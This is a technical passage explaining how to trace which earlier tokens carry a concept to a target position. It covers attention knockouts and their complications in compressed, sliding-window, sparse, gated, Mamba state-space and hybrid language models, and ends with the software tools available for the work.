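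Other layers compress much more. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 20 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash merge 128 tokens into each entry, which leaves about 780 entries for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Masking one of these entries removes a whole passage, so it can't show which word in the passage mattered.

### Sliding windows and sparse selection

A layer with a sliding window attends only to recent tokens. Tokens outside the window have an attention weight and a source contribution of exactly zero, so masking them has no effect in that layer. In Gemma 4 12B, 40 of the 48 layers have a window of 1,024 tokens, according to *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026). A token further back can reach the target directly only through the other eight layers.

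That paper placed a line stating a value either next to the question or at its original distance in a long text. Once the original distance exceeded 1,024 tokens, the model's next-token predictions for the two versions matched much less often. Most of the text in between was hidden, so relay tokens couldn't make up for the distance as they might in ordinary use. When the text is visible, a concept can cross many windows in steps, so a small direct contribution from a distant source is weak evidence that the source didn't matter.

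*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which only the first two layers are limited to a window of recent tokens. In DeepSeek-V4, the compressed layers also attend to recent tokens in uncompressed form. A recent token can therefore appear twice in the same attention row, once as itself and once as part of a compressed entry. Its contribution is the sum of both terms, and a knockout has to block both.

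In 21 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sparse selection limits each head to the 512 entries ranked highest by a small separate network called an indexer. The other entries contribute exactly zero, even if the head would have matched them strongly. If we mask an entry after the selection, the head reads the remaining 511, but if we mask it before, the entry ranked 513th takes its place and the score also includes whatever that entry adds. Masking after the selection isolates the source better, while masking before it is closer to what the model would do without the source.

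When an indexer selects which entries a head can attend to, a token can also steer attention by changing the indexer's query or key, which can determine whether the head can attend to the comma. Gradients tend not to capture this effect, because a small change does nothing until an entry crosses the cutoff.

### Learned sinks and gated outputs

DeepSeek-V4 gives each head a learned number $z$ that competes for attention without belonging to a token:

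$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}} + e^{z}} .$$

The weights now add up to less than 1, and the remaining weight moves no information. The report credits this technique to earlier work, including OpenAI's from 2025. If such a sink replaced the start token in head A and took the same weight of 0.70, the source contributions would stay at 0.10 and 0.25, and masking the comma would still leave 0.111.

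The sink changes two earlier rules. Spreading a baseline over the sources requires weights that add up to 1, so the sink's share of the baseline needs its own row. Raising a head's raw match with every token by the same amount now takes weight from the sink, whereas before it had no effect. Raising every match by 1 would increase head A's score from 0.35 to 0.63.

A gate is simpler to handle. *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* cites a 2025 design by Qiu and colleagues that learns gates on attention outputs. If a gate $g_i$ multiplies each entry of the head's averaged value vector, the source contribution becomes

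$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,(W_V x_j)\cdot(g_i \odot W_O^\top d).$$

This is exact when the gate is frozen. A gate of 0.5 throughout would halve all of head A's contributions. If the gate depends on the target's state, a token can also influence the result by opening or closing the gate, which the attention weights alone wouldn't show. A knockout leaves the gate in the same layer unchanged if that gate reads the state from before attention, but it can change gates in later layers.

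### A wider residual stream

DeepSeek-V4 also changes the sum on which tracing relies. Each position keeps several residual vectors instead of one, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, and every layer mixes them before adding its output:

$$X^{\ell+1} = B^{\ell} X^{\ell} + C^{\ell} F^{\ell}.$$

Here $F^\ell$ is the layer's output, $C^\ell$ sets how much of it goes to each row, and $B^\ell$ mixes the rows. The model computes $B^\ell$ and $C^\ell$ from the current state, so we have to freeze them at their values from the run. A head's contribution then passes through every later $B$ before we read the score.

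We can avoid most of this work by defining the concept score as the dot product of $d$ with the sum of the state's rows. DeepSeek constrains the columns of each $B$ to add up to 1, so mixing doesn't change this sum. We then only have to multiply each source contribution by the sum of the entries in $C^\ell$. The model enforces the constraint by repeated normalisation, so a small error remains. We also have to compute the concept direction from the summed states.

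### Layers with a recurrent state

State-space layers, such as those in Mamba models, update a fixed-size state at each position and compute their output from it instead of attending to earlier tokens. *Priming* (2026) describes this state as a fading memory, which inevitably loses information as the text grows.

We can still calculate how much of an earlier token's input reaches the target. In Mamba-2, a layer multiplies the state by a decay factor at each step, adds the new input, and reads the result. Unrolling these steps gives an output of $\sum_j K_{ij}\, y_j$, apart from a term for the target's own input, where $y_j$ is the input at position $j$ and

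$$K_{ij} = (C_i \cdot B_j)\,\Delta_j \exp\Big(A \sum_{r=j+1}^{i} \Delta_r\Big), \qquad A < 0 .$$

The number $K_{ij}$ acts as an attention weight. The vectors $C_i$ and $B_j$ act like a query and a key, $\Delta_j$ sets how strongly the layer writes token $j$, and the exponential is the decay since token $j$. The source contribution is $K_{ij}$ times the dot product of $y_j$ with the direction that the layer reads when it writes along $d$, adjusted for any gate and normalisation that follow. Unlike attention weights, the $K_{ij}$ can be negative and needn't add up to 1. Setting one to zero therefore leaves the others in that layer unchanged, so zeroing and masking are equivalent.

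Suppose the match and writing strength for the comma multiply to 0.2, and the state keeps nine tenths of its content at each of the six steps to the colon. The equivalent weight is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ = 0.106. With a dot product of 2.5, the comma contributes 0.27. If the period after "said" made the layer keep only a tenth at that step, the contribution would fall to 0.03. The period would have erased most of the sentiment, even if it contributed nothing along $d$. Xu and colleagues prove that a token's influence through decay doesn't depend on how much the target reads that token.

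### Mamba Knockout

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, used these equivalent weights to repeat the attention knockout on Mamba models. They set the weight between a source and the last token to zero in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the probability of the right answer. The ordinary Mamba-2 code never computes the weights, so they rewrote the layer to build the full matrix.

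The experiments covered Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and GPT-2. All received the same 672 factual prompts, which every model in the main comparison completed correctly. Additional runs with Llama 3 and Mistral models checked whether the differences came from the architecture.

| Blocked from the last token | Mamba models | GPT-2 |
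|---|---|---|
| Subject | Clear fall in the later middle layers | Clear fall in the later middle layers |
| Words expressing the relation | Matter mostly in late layers | Matter mostly in early layers |
| First token | Little effect | Strong effect |

These layers don't show the first-token effect, which fits the earlier explanation of attention sinks because they have no softmax. The absence of this effect also removes one of the complications in the original transformer experiments.

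In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues don't explain why. For Mamba-1, they traced the rise to the last layer alone, so a concept score measured before that layer wouldn't include it.

They also separated features by decay rate. Blocking the slowest-decaying third from the subject had nearly the same effect as blocking all features, while blocking the fastest third had little effect. Slow features are therefore a sensible place to start tracing over long distances, although Endy and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

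Their method covers only the recurrent sum. Mamba layers also contain a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, so the input at the comma may already include some information from "dreadful". A trace through such a layer can therefore be off by a few positions.

### Models that mix both kinds of layer

Many recent models combine attention with state-space layers. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B has 42 layers, including 21 Mamba-2 layers and only 4 attention layers. Even with attention from the colon to the comma blocked in all four, sentiment could still reach the colon through the Mamba-2 layers.

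A full knockout has to mask the attention weights and set the equivalent weights to zero over the same range of layers. If either block alone lowers the concept score by 0.05, but both together lower it by 0.30, each path could carry most of the sentiment without the other. From the attention knockout alone, we might have concluded that the comma hardly mattered. The combined block doesn't remove the comma's effect on the decay, which needs a separate test.

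When Xu and colleagues measured the effect of removing text from Nemotron's prompts, they removed it from the state-space path too. But their method reads only the four attention layers, and it was less accurate for Nemotron (F1 of 81.1) than for the three transformers (84.1 to 86.7). Reading Nemotron's prompts and outputs through any of those transformers worked slightly better (83.2 to 84.3), which is consistent with Nemotron's attention layers not capturing all of the text's influence. However, a second model can only predict which text mattered to Nemotron, and its heads aren't the ones that carried the concept.

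An attention layer's output also passes through the recurrent layers after it. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves limits on how much later layers can shrink or grow the difference this output makes to the token states. If each of five later layers can change the difference by at most 10% of its size, its final size is between 59% and 161% of the original. The limits apply to the states of all tokens together, so the part along $d$ at one position could still disappear.

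*Gated KalmaNet* (2025) explains that some models run attention and recurrent layers in parallel instead of in sequence. Both then receive the same input states, so blocking attention in one layer can affect the recurrent output only in later layers.

### Software

Hugging Face Transformers can run many open models with "eager" attention, which is slower but computes the attention weights explicitly. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) uses eager attention with DMI-Lib, a library for recording internal values while a model runs, to capture the attention weights from every head of Qwen3-0.6B on a 17-token prompt. That takes about 130,000 table entries. The same capture at 100,000 tokens would take about 4.5 trillion, so long prompts need the recomputed row instead.

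Cohen-Wang and colleagues have released code for AT2 that can recompute the relevant weights from hidden states and mask chosen sources. Xu and colleagues built their version in PyTorch on top of the Transformers library. For state-space layers, Endy and colleagues have released their knockout code, including the rewritten Mamba-2 layer.

These tools supply the weights and the blocks, but projecting onto $d$ usually takes a few extra lines of code. Models like DeepSeek-V4 need more work because a hook written for ordinary attention would miss the compression, the learned sink and the wider residual stream. DeepSeek's open implementation is a better guide for writing such hooks than its report, which leaves out some details and refers readers to the code.
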